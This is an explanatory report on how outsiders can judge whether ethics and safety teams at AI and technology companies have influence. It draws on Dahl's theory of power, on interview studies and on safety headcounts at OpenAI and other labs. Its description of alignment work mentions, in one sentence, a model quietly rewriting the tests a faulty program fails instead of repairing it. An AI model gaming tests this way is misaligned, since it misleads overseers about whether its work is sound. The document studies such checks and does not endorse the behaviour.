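# How to tell whether ethics and safety teams in AI and technology companies have influence

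## What counts as influence for an ethics or safety team?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) or run large online services employ people to find and reduce the harm their products do. A group of these people is an ethics or safety team, whatever the company calls it. Some teams test products before release, some write rules for their use, and some do research. Other people build and sell the products, usually to a deadline, and the team has to persuade or require them to change what they do. Journalists, regulators, customers and prospective employees have reasons to ask whether the team succeeds. They can most easily find out how many people the team employs and who those people are. Whether this information shows that the team has influence depends on what counts as influence.

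### The teams and their work

A responsible AI team works on fairness, privacy and similar effects a system has on people. It might measure whether a face recognition product makes more mistakes with darker faces than with lighter ones, and ask the engineers to close the gap before the product goes on sale. A trust and safety team deals with what users do to one another. For example, it decides whether a social network should remove a post that gives a stranger's home address. An alignment team studies whether an AI model pursues the goals its developers intended. It might check whether a model repairs a faulty program or quietly rewrites the tests that the program fails.

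OpenAI uses the term "preparedness team" for a team that works on rare and very severe harms. A typical task would be to measure how much a new model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" capability of this sort until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

These labels are loose. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes interviews with people who do ethics work in Silicon Valley under titles such as "responsible AI lead" and "civil liberties lead", and with heads of product and legal teams. Labels also change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned areas of preparedness work, including biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026),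 a spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders for these areas all reported to its head of safety. It would be hard to tell from the names on OpenAI's organisation chart whether anything had changed.

### Influence as a difference

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed a test that suits ethics and safety teams well: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all comply, but nobody would call this power, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the same drivers down a side street does have power over them. Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably, but "influence" is the better word for these teams because few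 of them can command anybody.

The test measures A's power over B as the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not act. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor doesn't change that chance, so it gives the professor no power over Jones's reading. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in 100, so the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

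In a hypothetical example, a company is about to launch a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Its safety team advises it to wait three months and add a check that the speaker has consented. The table gives invented probabilities for three companies in this position.

| Company | Chance of a delay with the team's advice | Chance of a delay without it | Influence on this decision |
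|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Much of the trouble in judging ethics and safety teams comes from confusing how often a company agrees with its team's advice with how much influence the team has. Company B almost always does what its team advises, but the team has no influence because the lawyers had already decided on a delay. Company C rejects its team's advice seven times in ten, yet the team has influence because without it the launch would always go ahead on time.

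Dahl added that A's action has to come before B's response and that the two have to be connected. In his example, a company president gets immediate compliance with every new policy, but the head of sales had proposed each one to the president first. A safety team is in the same position as the president if it announces a delay that the head of product had already chosen.

A standing team's influence is the difference between what the company does and what it would do if the team didn't exist, not just if the team had stayed silent on a given day. Product staff may drop a risky feature before any review because they expect the team to object. This effect is called anticipation, and it means a team can have influence without giving any advice.

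Dahl admitted two difficulties with his definition. First, it presupposes observations that "may not always or even frequently be possible". A company launches a given product once, with or without the team's advice, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Second, influence has several dimensions and no common scale. Dahl could get each of ten students to attend a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought there was no answer to which of them had more power. Nor is there an answer to whether a team that always gets its way on the wording of warnings has more influence than one that stops one dangerous launch in five. An outsider therefore has to work from indicators, which are observable signs of an influence nobody can observe directly, and has to say what the influence is over.

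### Where a unit's power comes from

If single decisions are so hard to observe, we can instead ask which positions in an organisation tend to give a unit influence. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) explain the power of departments rather than individuals. They define a contingency as a need of one department that another department's activities affect, and argue that the more contingencies a department controls, the more power it has. Their example is a group of engineers who repair breakdowns. When a machine fails, several production lines stop, and nobody knows when that will happen. The engineers gain power by removing this uncertainty.

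According to this theory, a department gains such control by coping with uncertainty that would otherwise trouble other departments, by being hard to replace, and by being central. A department is central if its work connects with the work of many others and their work would suffer quickly if its work stopped.

The evidence for the theory is respectable, but it comes from organizations quite unlike AI and technology companies. The team tested it on departments in small breweries and packaging factories, and Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that the results were clear. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power* (Saunders, 1990) found partial support for a modified version, based on questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities.

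Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, apply the theory to AI companies. An ethics office can cope with uncertainty about how users will behave, how regulators will react and whom a design will hurt. It is hard to replace if its staff know ethics, have enough technical skill to spot the engineering choices that matter morally, and get on with engineers. They think many real offices fail the condition of centrality. Pressure from customers and the public, from governments, or from powerful people in or around the company, such as investors or hard-to-replace employees, could make an office indispensable. For instance, if a law requires an assessment before a product goes on sale, the business needs people who can carry it out.

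### Symbolic offices, and powerful ones that fail

They conclude from this that an ethics office is symbolic if and only if it lacks power in the sense just described. By "symbolic" they mean that the office advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not promote them, however thoughtful and sincere its staff may be.

One half of the claim is nearly true by definition, since a unit that constrains what other units do is changing something. The other half, that an office without this kind of power changes nothing, faces an objection that the paper discusses. Suppose an office only puts up posters about social responsibility, and some researchers who see them start to think about consequences they would have ignored. Biddle and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that such an office is still merely performative, and that performative offices are a common route to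 "ethics washing", signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. In saying this, they concede the objection, because if the posters alter what researchers build, the office has passed Dahl's test, which is the starting point of their own account of power.

Centrality raises a bigger problem. A unit is central if the company's main work would quickly suffer without it, but a safety team often exercises its influence by slowing that work down. If a company closed a team that blocks one dangerous launch a year, the rest of the company would carry on as before, perhaps a little faster. Biddle and colleagues treat the ease with which technology companies have closed ethics offices as evidence that the offices were not central. That seems right, but the offices may still have changed what the companies did. The three conditions are therefore better read as reasons to expect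 influence than as a definition of it. A symbolic team is then one that a company presents as promoting ethics or safety but that does not change what the company does.

Nor does power guarantee good results, as Biddle and colleagues show with three offices that have power and fail anyway.

- The under-resourced office is effective wherever it looks, but it cannot look at much. If it can examine 20 of a company's 400 projects and improves half of those, it has changed 10 projects and left 380 unexamined.
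- The selectively committed office usually enforces its principles but gives way when that is inconvenient. A company might send every product to ethical review except the ones that are late, and the rushed launches may be the ones that most need it.
- The co-opted office uses its power partly to protect wrongdoing. In their example it makes sure that research subjects give informed consent, and meanwhile covers up misconduct that would cost the company money and reputation.

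In Dahl's terms, the under-resourced office has influence over too few things, and the selectively committed office loses its influence on the decisions where it would matter most. The co-opted office has plenty of influence, but some of it is in the wrong direction. Finding that a team is not symbolic therefore leaves open how many things it influences, whether these include the most important decisions, and in what direction it influences them.

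### Google's advisory council of 2019

Biddle and colleagues' main example is Google's external advisory council, which never met. Walker (2019) announced the council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight outside experts would consider Google's hardest questions under its AI principles, such as face recognition. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Members were unpaid and their recommendations were not binding. According to AI Business, in *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, 2,300 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

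Biddle and colleagues saw Google's council as a clear case of an office without power. It stood outside the company, met rarely, and could have disappeared at any time without disturbing research and development. Joanna Bryson, one of the eight members, gave a different view in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019). Bryson wrote that the first meeting was to spend a whole day testing a proposed policy on face recognition, that Google had picked people likely to be blunt, and that nobody had intended the council to control the company. Bryson also wrote that "we'll never know" whether the members might have agreed on something for Google to act on.

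Bryson is right about that much. The council's advice had no influence on Google's policies, because it gave none, and we can only guess what it would have achieved. It would probably have been little, since four meetings a year leave little time to learn how a company of Google's size works. But the fact that its advice was non-binding proves less than critics assumed. OpenAI describes its own Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal safety leaders, as making recommendations on which the company's leadership takes the final decision, and such advice can carry weight if leaders habitually take it. By contrast, *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2024) points out that Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. A proposal from Vox, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019),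 would have helped more than any argument about the council's design. It said that a better board would publish specific recommendations, and Google would tell the public whether it had followed them and why.

### Why a company might keep a team that changes nothing

Cynicism is only one possible explanation for a symbolic team. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because these count as marks of a properly run organisation in law, in the professions and in public opinion. Their examples include safety and pollution programmes. Having such a department brings legitimacy and resources, but following its rules to the letter would get in the way of daily work. So organisations keep the formal structure and do the work as practical needs require. Meyer and Rowan called this lasting gap between stated policies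 and daily practice "decoupling".

They also described how organisations maintain the gap. Managers leave goals vague, delegate to professionals and avoid collecting data on results, and inspection becomes ceremonial. In their example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. An AI company would be doing the same if its team reviewed every product and the company published the number of reviews, but nobody recorded whether a review ever changed a product.

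People can take part in such arrangements without acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that the confidence people show in them is "in no way fraudulent", and that the arrangements depend on everyone assuming that everyone else is doing the job properly. Team members' sincerity is therefore poor evidence that their company listens to them.

Their paper is theoretical, draws its examples largely from schools, hospitals and public services, and does not estimate how common decoupling is. It predicts that decoupling should be most common where results are hard to appraise, and harm that did not happen is especially hard to appraise. Research on technology companies fits this prediction. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, use decoupling to explain why AI ethics workers have to rely on persuasion and diplomacy where the company's structure has not changed.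 Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, cite earlier studies of privacy staff, whose procedures often satisfied regulators on the surface but did little to protect consumers.

Decoupling is hard for an outsider to detect because the office, the published principles and the well-known head of department look the same whether or not the company acts on the team's advice.

### Six kinds of indicator

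The things an outsider might observe fall into six groups.

| Indicator | What an observer would look at |
|---|---|
| Size | Staff numbers in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one), and their share of the workforce |
| Make-up | The members' professions, experience, seniority and backgrounds |
| Resources | The money, computing power and time before a launch that the team controls |
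| Decision rights | Formal powers to be consulted, to approve, to delay or to refuse |
| Follow-through | The share of recommendations that the company carried out, with a check that it really did |
| Treatment of dissent | What happens to people who object: promotion, neglect, dismissal or departure |

Dahl's analysis suggests how to rank the signs of a team's influence. Dahl distinguished the base of someone's power, meaning everything that person could draw on, from the means of using it and the response this produces. A base has no effect until somebody uses it. A team's size, make-up and resources belong to its base, while its decision rights are mostly means. Dahl thought that people study bases and means as clues to responses, and would hardly need them to compare power if they could observe the responses directly. Biddle and colleagues reach a similar position. In their list of questions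 for companies, budget, staff numbers and qualifications help to show whether an office is under-resourced, but are not needed to decide whether it has power.

Follow-through comes closest to measuring how a company responds to its team, but it supplies only half of Dahl's subtraction because it doesn't show how often the company would have done the same thing anyway. Company B, whose team had no influence, would score 95 per cent. The treatment of dissent affects whether a team can safely use its formal powers, and also how to interpret the other figures. A team whose members lose their jobs for objecting will soon make only recommendations that nobody minds, and its follow-through rate will go up.

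## What do people who work in these teams say decides their influence?

The staff of ethics and safety teams are well placed to say which of these indicators matter, because they know when in a project somebody asked for their advice and often what happened after they gave it. Researchers have been interviewing them since about 2019, mostly at technology companies and mostly about responsible AI. We know much less about alignment and preparedness teams.

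*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on interviews with 25 people. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and most of the others did or had done ethics work at technology companies. The ethics workers generally found their colleagues agreeable and willing to help, but they ran into difficulties when their advice would require somebody to spend time or money.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

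Product managers decide what a product team works on and when, and they tended to resist advice that would delay a launch. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support a team that got in the way of a launch. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape it. But product teams often came to them only after training the model, when the launch date was already close.

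Many companies also set priorities by a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge staff by how much they add to them. An ethics team needs very strong evidence to do anything that lowers one of these figures. An intern whom the researchers call James worked at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. He had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing activity down. He never saw evidence conclusive enough to show this, partly because the company's data systems did not support the work, so engagement stayed the priority. Engineers elsewhere asked what score a model needed to count as fair, such as 80 or 85 per cent, and ethics staff often had no answer.

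James's team had three managers during his three months there. Such reorganisations especially harm a team without formal authority, because it relies on personal relationships. One interviewee, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. That approach depends on colleagues who have come to trust the person offering help. If a reorganisation moves those colleagues elsewhere, the ethics team loses influence even though its size and name stay the same.

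When no procedure obliges a company to deal with an objection, the person who raises it takes a personal risk. Promotions depended on launches and metrics, so anyone who slowed a launch could expect it to hurt their career. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at one company, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle there one day without any protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger duty to speak up and sometimes met hostility when they did. The researchers had no records of promotions or dismissals, so they could not say how often objecting harmed a career, but fear of harm can be enough to keep people quiet.

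Some staff outside the ethics teams had little contact with them. Siva, a director at a large technology company, had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an ethics team at their company. Six replies are too few to estimate a rate, but the question is useful because product staff cannot change a feature in anticipation of a team's objections if they do not know that the team exists.

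### Which work reached products

*Minimum Viable Ethics* draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies or had recently done so. They had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem has little effect on a product team, but fixing it may delay the product or remove a feature that sells it.

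One team got a fairness measure into its company's system for A/B tests, in which engineers compare two versions of a product on real users. The engineers could see the measure beside the business figures, but nothing required them to act on it. Another company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Even so, before a major launch, somebody told an ethics team there that it had three months to do its best and that its findings would not matter.

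Three arguments did move product teams.

- **Law.** This was the most effective. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, no amount of disagreement from executives would prevent it.
- **Product quality.** Teams presented false or offensive answers from a language model as faults that would put customers off.
- **Crisis.** During elections, public unrest or bad press, companies let their ethics teams intervene more heavily than usual. One engineer's emergency tool for sorting sensitive content grew into a lasting project.

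Work that fitted none of these arguments seldom went ahead. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to do it if it carried no legal risk and badly hurt the product. Another interviewee wanted to promote local civic content on a social network, but the product team objected that it was too small a part of the platform to affect its main goals. Teams sometimes compromised. Before the launch of a generative AI product, an ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted the more cautious advice about other parts of the system.

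By Dahl's test, the successes are harder to interpret than the compromise. The company's lawyers might have insisted on a change anyway, unless only the team had noticed that the law applied. A change is better evidence of influence if the company gave something up to make it and neither the law nor customers required it. The cautious settings in the generative AI product look like an example, though we don't know what the product team would have chosen by itself.

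Where a review was compulsory, product teams expected it and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Some ethics staff narrowed their requests because they expected a refusal. Both habits would make an ethics team's advice look more successful, but only the product teams' preparation is a sign of influence.

### What changed between 2019 and 2025

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The studies describe severely understaffed teams and deadlines too short for a proper evaluation. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and start-ups gave even less support than large companies.

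The later studies also report improvements. Before about 2023, fairness testing usually began because one employee cared about it or a scandal had broken. Since then, many practitioners have described regular procedures. Companies have created dedicated jobs for responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Some have replaced voluntary guidelines with mandatory checks and internal audits, or set up steering committees to oversee the work. At some companies, good model documentation now counts towards an employee's performance goals. In one study, 26 practitioners interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

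The two sets of findings are compatible. The figure of 120 is the number of papers over the whole period that mention a problem, so it doesn't measure what share of companies have the problem or whether it is getting rarer. The new jobs and committees are real, but a company can keep such formal arrangements separate from its daily practice. Deng and colleagues warn of this, and note that the few existing review boards often lack clear authority. There is therefore good evidence that companies have created more ethics jobs and committees, but much weaker evidence that these change products.

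*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a rare study that observed people at work, gives some reason to doubt that good procedures and support are enough to give a team influence. It combined interviews, observation and working sessions inside one organisation. The governance team there had well-structured procedures, explained them clearly and coached anyone who wanted help, but other staff largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer would use them only if the organisation made her. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

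The developer's remark is evidence from only one organisation, but it agrees with what ethics staff say elsewhere, that optional procedures reach mainly the people who already care. Making a review compulsory is not enough either, as the team with three months and no say found out. A compulsory review ensures that a team sees the product, but does not by itself require anyone to act on what the team finds.

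### Product managers and the scope to act

Ethics staff tend to regard product managers as the people who decide. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people with jobs in product management, most of them in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. All of them used generative AI at work or built it into products.

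The product managers saw themselves as guardrails who upheld standards set by people above them, not as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is ethical enough to launch. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the matter. One said they simply trusted that colleagues had approved. So the ethics team may wait for the product manager to decide, while the product manager relies on the ethics team or an executive. An outsider should therefore ask who has to answer an objection, since possibly nobody does.

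About 80 per cent of the survey's respondents had taken at least one step towards responsible use. The most common step, taken by 47 per cent, was protecting private data, which one person can do with little effort. Only 25 per cent had audited a generative AI tool, and 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

Smith and colleagues compared these steps with conditions at the respondents' workplaces. Commitment from leaders, written principles and policies on generative AI were each associated with all eight practices they examined. Clear incentives were associated with six, including audits and adversarial testing. The strongest association was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44.

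That number compares odds rather than probabilities, so it is easy to read too much into it. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose that 5 per cent of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, which is a probability of 43 per cent. That is a large difference, but in this example people at companies with a policy are between eight and nine times as likely to do the testing, not fourteen times as the paper's summary states.

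The survey also doesn't show that policies cause testing. A company that already tests its systems may write a policy to describe what it does, or a company may do both because it takes safety seriously. The same respondents reported both the conditions and the practices, and someone who does adversarial testing is more likely to know that a policy exists. The result is a reason to look for policies and incentives, but it doesn't show how much difference they make.

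### The freedom to object

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what they call "license to critique", the freedom to raise concerns that a company's guidelines don't list. Their 16 participants came from three teams at two companies and from one group of activists. Each team played a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from discussions at work.

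At work, people limited themselves to problems they considered "in scope", meaning those the team could act on, which were usually technical faults in a particular product. One participant recalled that somebody had raised the effect of large language models on the climate without success, because the company had told staff to use them. Engineers sometimes dismissed a concern as too unlikely to ever happen. The questions on the company's ethics forms narrowed the discussion further because they covered specific matters, such as whether a system used protected demographic information.

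People's willingness to speak also depended on who was in the room. One woman had begun to save her disagreements for the subjects she felt most strongly about after hearing that she was too negative at work. Another participant would discuss the monitoring software on employees' laptops with peers but not in front of managers. Junior staff and people without an engineering background were also more hesitant. However, an ethics team that played the game with its manager reported that everyone could speak freely.

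The game prompted a member of a team that built AI-enabled hardware for factories to tell his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it before, though the team often discussed safety. If experience this relevant can stay hidden within a team, a short list of recorded objections is weak evidence that its members have few worries.

Widder and colleagues caution against applying their results elsewhere without further study, which is sensible because their study included only 12 company employees. They also doubt that the game would change any product, because people spoke freely only when nothing depended on what they said.

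### What interviews cannot show

Almost all of this evidence is what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Dahl's test requires comparing what a company decides with and without an ethics team's involvement, which researchers have hardly ever done.

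The staff of ethics teams can't make the comparison either. Many of those interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* said they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. They may underestimate their influence because they don't see the features that product staff drop in advance, or overestimate it by taking credit for changes that the lawyers would have required anyway.

The people who agree to talk may also be unrepresentative. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on 25 interviews. The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get them, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. If people on teams with influence were more or less willing to talk than people on teams without it, the interviews would give a skewed picture of how common influence is.

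| Who is readier to talk | Interviews from the 50 with influence | Interviews from the 100 without | Share of interviewees without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated staff | 5 (10% agree) | 20 (20% agree) | 80% |
| Staff at companies that listen | 15 (30% agree) | 10 (10% agree) | 40% |

The true share is 67 per cent in both rows. Nobody knows which row is closer to the real studies, so interview findings are not a sound basis for estimating how many teams lack influence.

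The studies also cover some places much better than others. Deng and colleagues count 130 of the 161 as including US participants, although elsewhere they put the American share at 38 per cent. Only nine included participants from Asia. Most did not focus on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies researchers still need to study. Findings about a fairness team at a social network may not hold for a team that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

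Technology companies are also involved in the research. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* has one author at Google Research. Google funded the study of product managers. These ties did not obviously soften the findings, which are mostly unflattering to the industry. Access is a more likely problem, because companies can decide which teams researchers meet. Widder and colleagues found that many of the teams they approached were reluctant to take part.

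Interviews are good evidence of how a team can lose influence, though they can't show how often it happens. Several independent studies describe the same problems: teams are brought in late, they lack authority, and people are rewarded for launching quickly. It seems unlikely that so many people at different companies would invent these problems.

### Facts worth measuring

Each of these problems suggests something that a company could record and an outsider could ask for.

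| Problem that staff describe | Fact worth measuring |
|---|---|
| Advice comes too late | How long before launch the team first sees a product |
| Product teams can ignore findings | How often a product fails one of the team's tests and launches anyway |
| Nobody knows who decides | Which person must accept or reject an objection, and whether that person must give reasons |
| Launches earn promotions | Whether safety goals count in the appraisals of product managers and executives |
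| The team cannot test properly | Whether it has its own engineers and can test the version that users will get |
| Reorganisations break relationships | How often the team's manager and reporting line have changed |
| People hold back | How many objections staff record, and what happens to those who make them |

The second fact comes closest to measuring influence directly. *Minimum Viable Ethics* contains a practical way to collect it. If a company builds a measure of bias into its A/B tests, it can count how often it approves an update that exceeds the bias limit. The count would be most informative if the ethics team, rather than the product staff, had set the limit.

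Recording who else wanted the changes that did happen helps show how much influence the team had. For example, a team might list 30 product changes in a year. If the legal department would have required 18 of them anyway and the product teams had already planned another 8, only 4 happened because of the team. Reporting only the 30 would greatly exaggerate the team's influence, although the 4 might include the most important change of the year.

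Staff numbers belong alongside these facts because understaffing is a common complaint. But doubling a team would do little about most of the problems in the table. For example, even a team of 40 will be too late to change the design if product managers call it in a week before launch.

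## What does the size of a team show?

Published counts of OpenAI's safety staff differ more than tenfold, largely because they include different jobs. We can learn little from a headcount unless we know who made it and which jobs it covers.

### The published counts

Revelio Labs' *Self-Regulation in AI* (2023), by a company that analyses workforce data, gives a picture from three years ago. Fewer than 20 per cent of companies investing in AI had a dedicated AI ethics team, and fewer than 5 per cent of companies with large AI teams had more than five AI ethics experts. At OpenAI, 3.23 per cent of AI employees worked on ethics and policy. Microsoft and Meta had fewer than three such people per 100 AI employees. (The article's summary puts OpenAI below three as well, which contradicts its own figure.)

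These are shares of the people who work on AI, so they are higher than shares of the whole workforce would be. If a company has 30 ethics staff, 1,000 AI employees and 10,000 employees in total, its ethics staff are 3 per cent of its AI employees but 0.3 per cent of its workforce.

The best-known recent count comes from Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

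Olson called this a rough estimate, and Mentat notes that the column does not explain its method or define a safety role. The average also combines very different team sizes. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200. If the 373 includes both, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together have about 170.

The figure for OpenAI has better support than the rest. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, gave it while testifying in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Kolter also named the teams. They include the preparedness and alignment teams, a safety systems team that works on guardrails and evaluations, a model policy team that writes the rules for model behavior, and teams that carry out investigations.

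*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey posted on the online forum LessWrong, has much lower numbers. It lists 15 full-time equivalents in technical safety research at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. A separate list of governance staff adds 10 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made "an intuitive guess".

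Readers of the survey thought some of the numbers were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the compiler's estimates for past years had risen since an earlier version, and suggested that the field's true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The compiler attributed the rise partly to a change of method, but agreed that the survey could miss many employees who work on safety only some of the time.

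Stock-market filings may give outsiders firmer figures for total staff. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, was filed for a planned public sale of shares. Under US rules, companies making such filings must disclose their number of employees if it is material to investors. The rules have no category for safety staff, so a company can decide whether to count them separately and whom to include.

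### Fifteen people or two hundred

OpenAI therefore has 15 safety staff by one count and about 200 by the other. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. The survey's 15 do technical safety research full-time, whereas Kolter's 200 include people who build guardrails, write rules and investigate. Hiring may also explain part of the gap, since the counts are about a year apart. Even if the survey missed half of OpenAI's technical safety researchers, the corrected figure would be only 30.

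Both definitions are valid for different purposes. The narrow one is better for judging how much effort OpenAI puts into the unsolved problem of controlling very capable models. Judging whether the company can deal with harmful uses of ChatGPT requires the broad one.

The size of the whole company also matters. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 people by the end of 2026. The table uses 4,000 as a round figure for OpenAI's workforce before the expansion.

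| Safety staff counted | Share of 4,000 employees | Share of 8,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 5% | 2.5% |

The highest share is about 27 times the lowest, and a journalist could defend any of the four.

Whether a fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent matters depends on what the new employees do. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related work made up 28 per cent of OpenAI's open jobs in March 2026, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. If most of the new staff sell existing products, the safety team has about as many models to test as before, although more customers may mean more misuse to investigate. If the new staff build products, the same 200 people have far more to review. Comparing safety staff with the number of launches, or with the number of people who build products, would be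 more informative than comparing them with the whole workforce.

### Staff who are hard to count

A company can change its safety headcount without hiring or dismissing anyone. Suppose it has a safety team of 20 and gives the title "safety engineer" to 40 engineers who already test its products for faults. Its safety headcount triples to 60, but the company does no more safety work than before.

Reorganisation can have the opposite effect. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July, two months after Kolter's testimony, that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Outsiders will find it harder to identify the safety staff in a merged department. Two safety teams that OpenAI dissolved earlier raise a similar problem, because Kolter said that other teams were doing some of their research. Subtracting everyone on those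 teams would therefore exaggerate the loss, but it would also be wrong to assume that all of their work continued.

Some companies place safety specialists inside product teams. These specialists see a design early, which the interview studies suggest is a large advantage, but they may report to a product manager who wants to launch on time. A count based on the organisation chart could leave them out, and one based on job titles would count them the same as people in an independent team.

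Team size is even harder to interpret when people split their time between safety and other work. A company with four full-time safety staff and 60 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety could truthfully report 4 dedicated staff, 10 full-time equivalents or 64 people who work on safety. The full-time equivalent figure is the best guide to how much work gets done, provided that the engineers actually spend that time on safety, which can easily be lost to other work when a deadline approaches.

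A count of dedicated staff can mislead, as the case of X, formerly Twitter, shows. In June 2023 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, used its legal powers to ask the company how it dealt with online hate. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), X had no staff dedicated to hateful conduct the day before Musk bought the company in October 2022, and none seven months later. X said that a broader team handled hateful conduct together with related policies. The number of dedicated staff therefore stayed at zero even though X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 per cent.

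The same set of figures shows a proportionally smaller cut in content moderators when contractors are included. The number of moderators X employed directly fell from 107 to 51, and the number working as contractors fell from 2,613 to 2,305. eSafety's press release, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, correctly stated that the number of directly employed moderators had fallen by more than half. But 96 per cent of the moderators had been contractors, and the total fell by 13 per cent, from 2,720 to 2,356.

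The total is the better guide to how many posts people can review. The number of employees may be more useful for judging influence, since a contractor who applies the rules probably has little say in writing them.

### Job postings and publications

Companies seldom publish their safety headcounts, so some researchers have looked for substitutes. Denain and Hutcheson, writing for the research group Epoch AI, analysed the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. Research of all kinds made up 12 per cent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety jobs separately, so these figures give only a loose upper limit on hiring for safety research. OpenAI's 21 jobs in chip development were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 open jobs, about 50 of them in research. An unknown share of those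 50 would be in safety research, and safety jobs in areas such as policy or investigations might be counted under other headings.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that open jobs show who a company wants to hire rather than who already works there. One advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none. Hiring may also only replace people who leave. If 20 people a year leave a safety team of 100, the company has to hire 20 a year to keep it the same size. A burst of safety hiring could therefore mean that the team is growing or that many people are leaving it.

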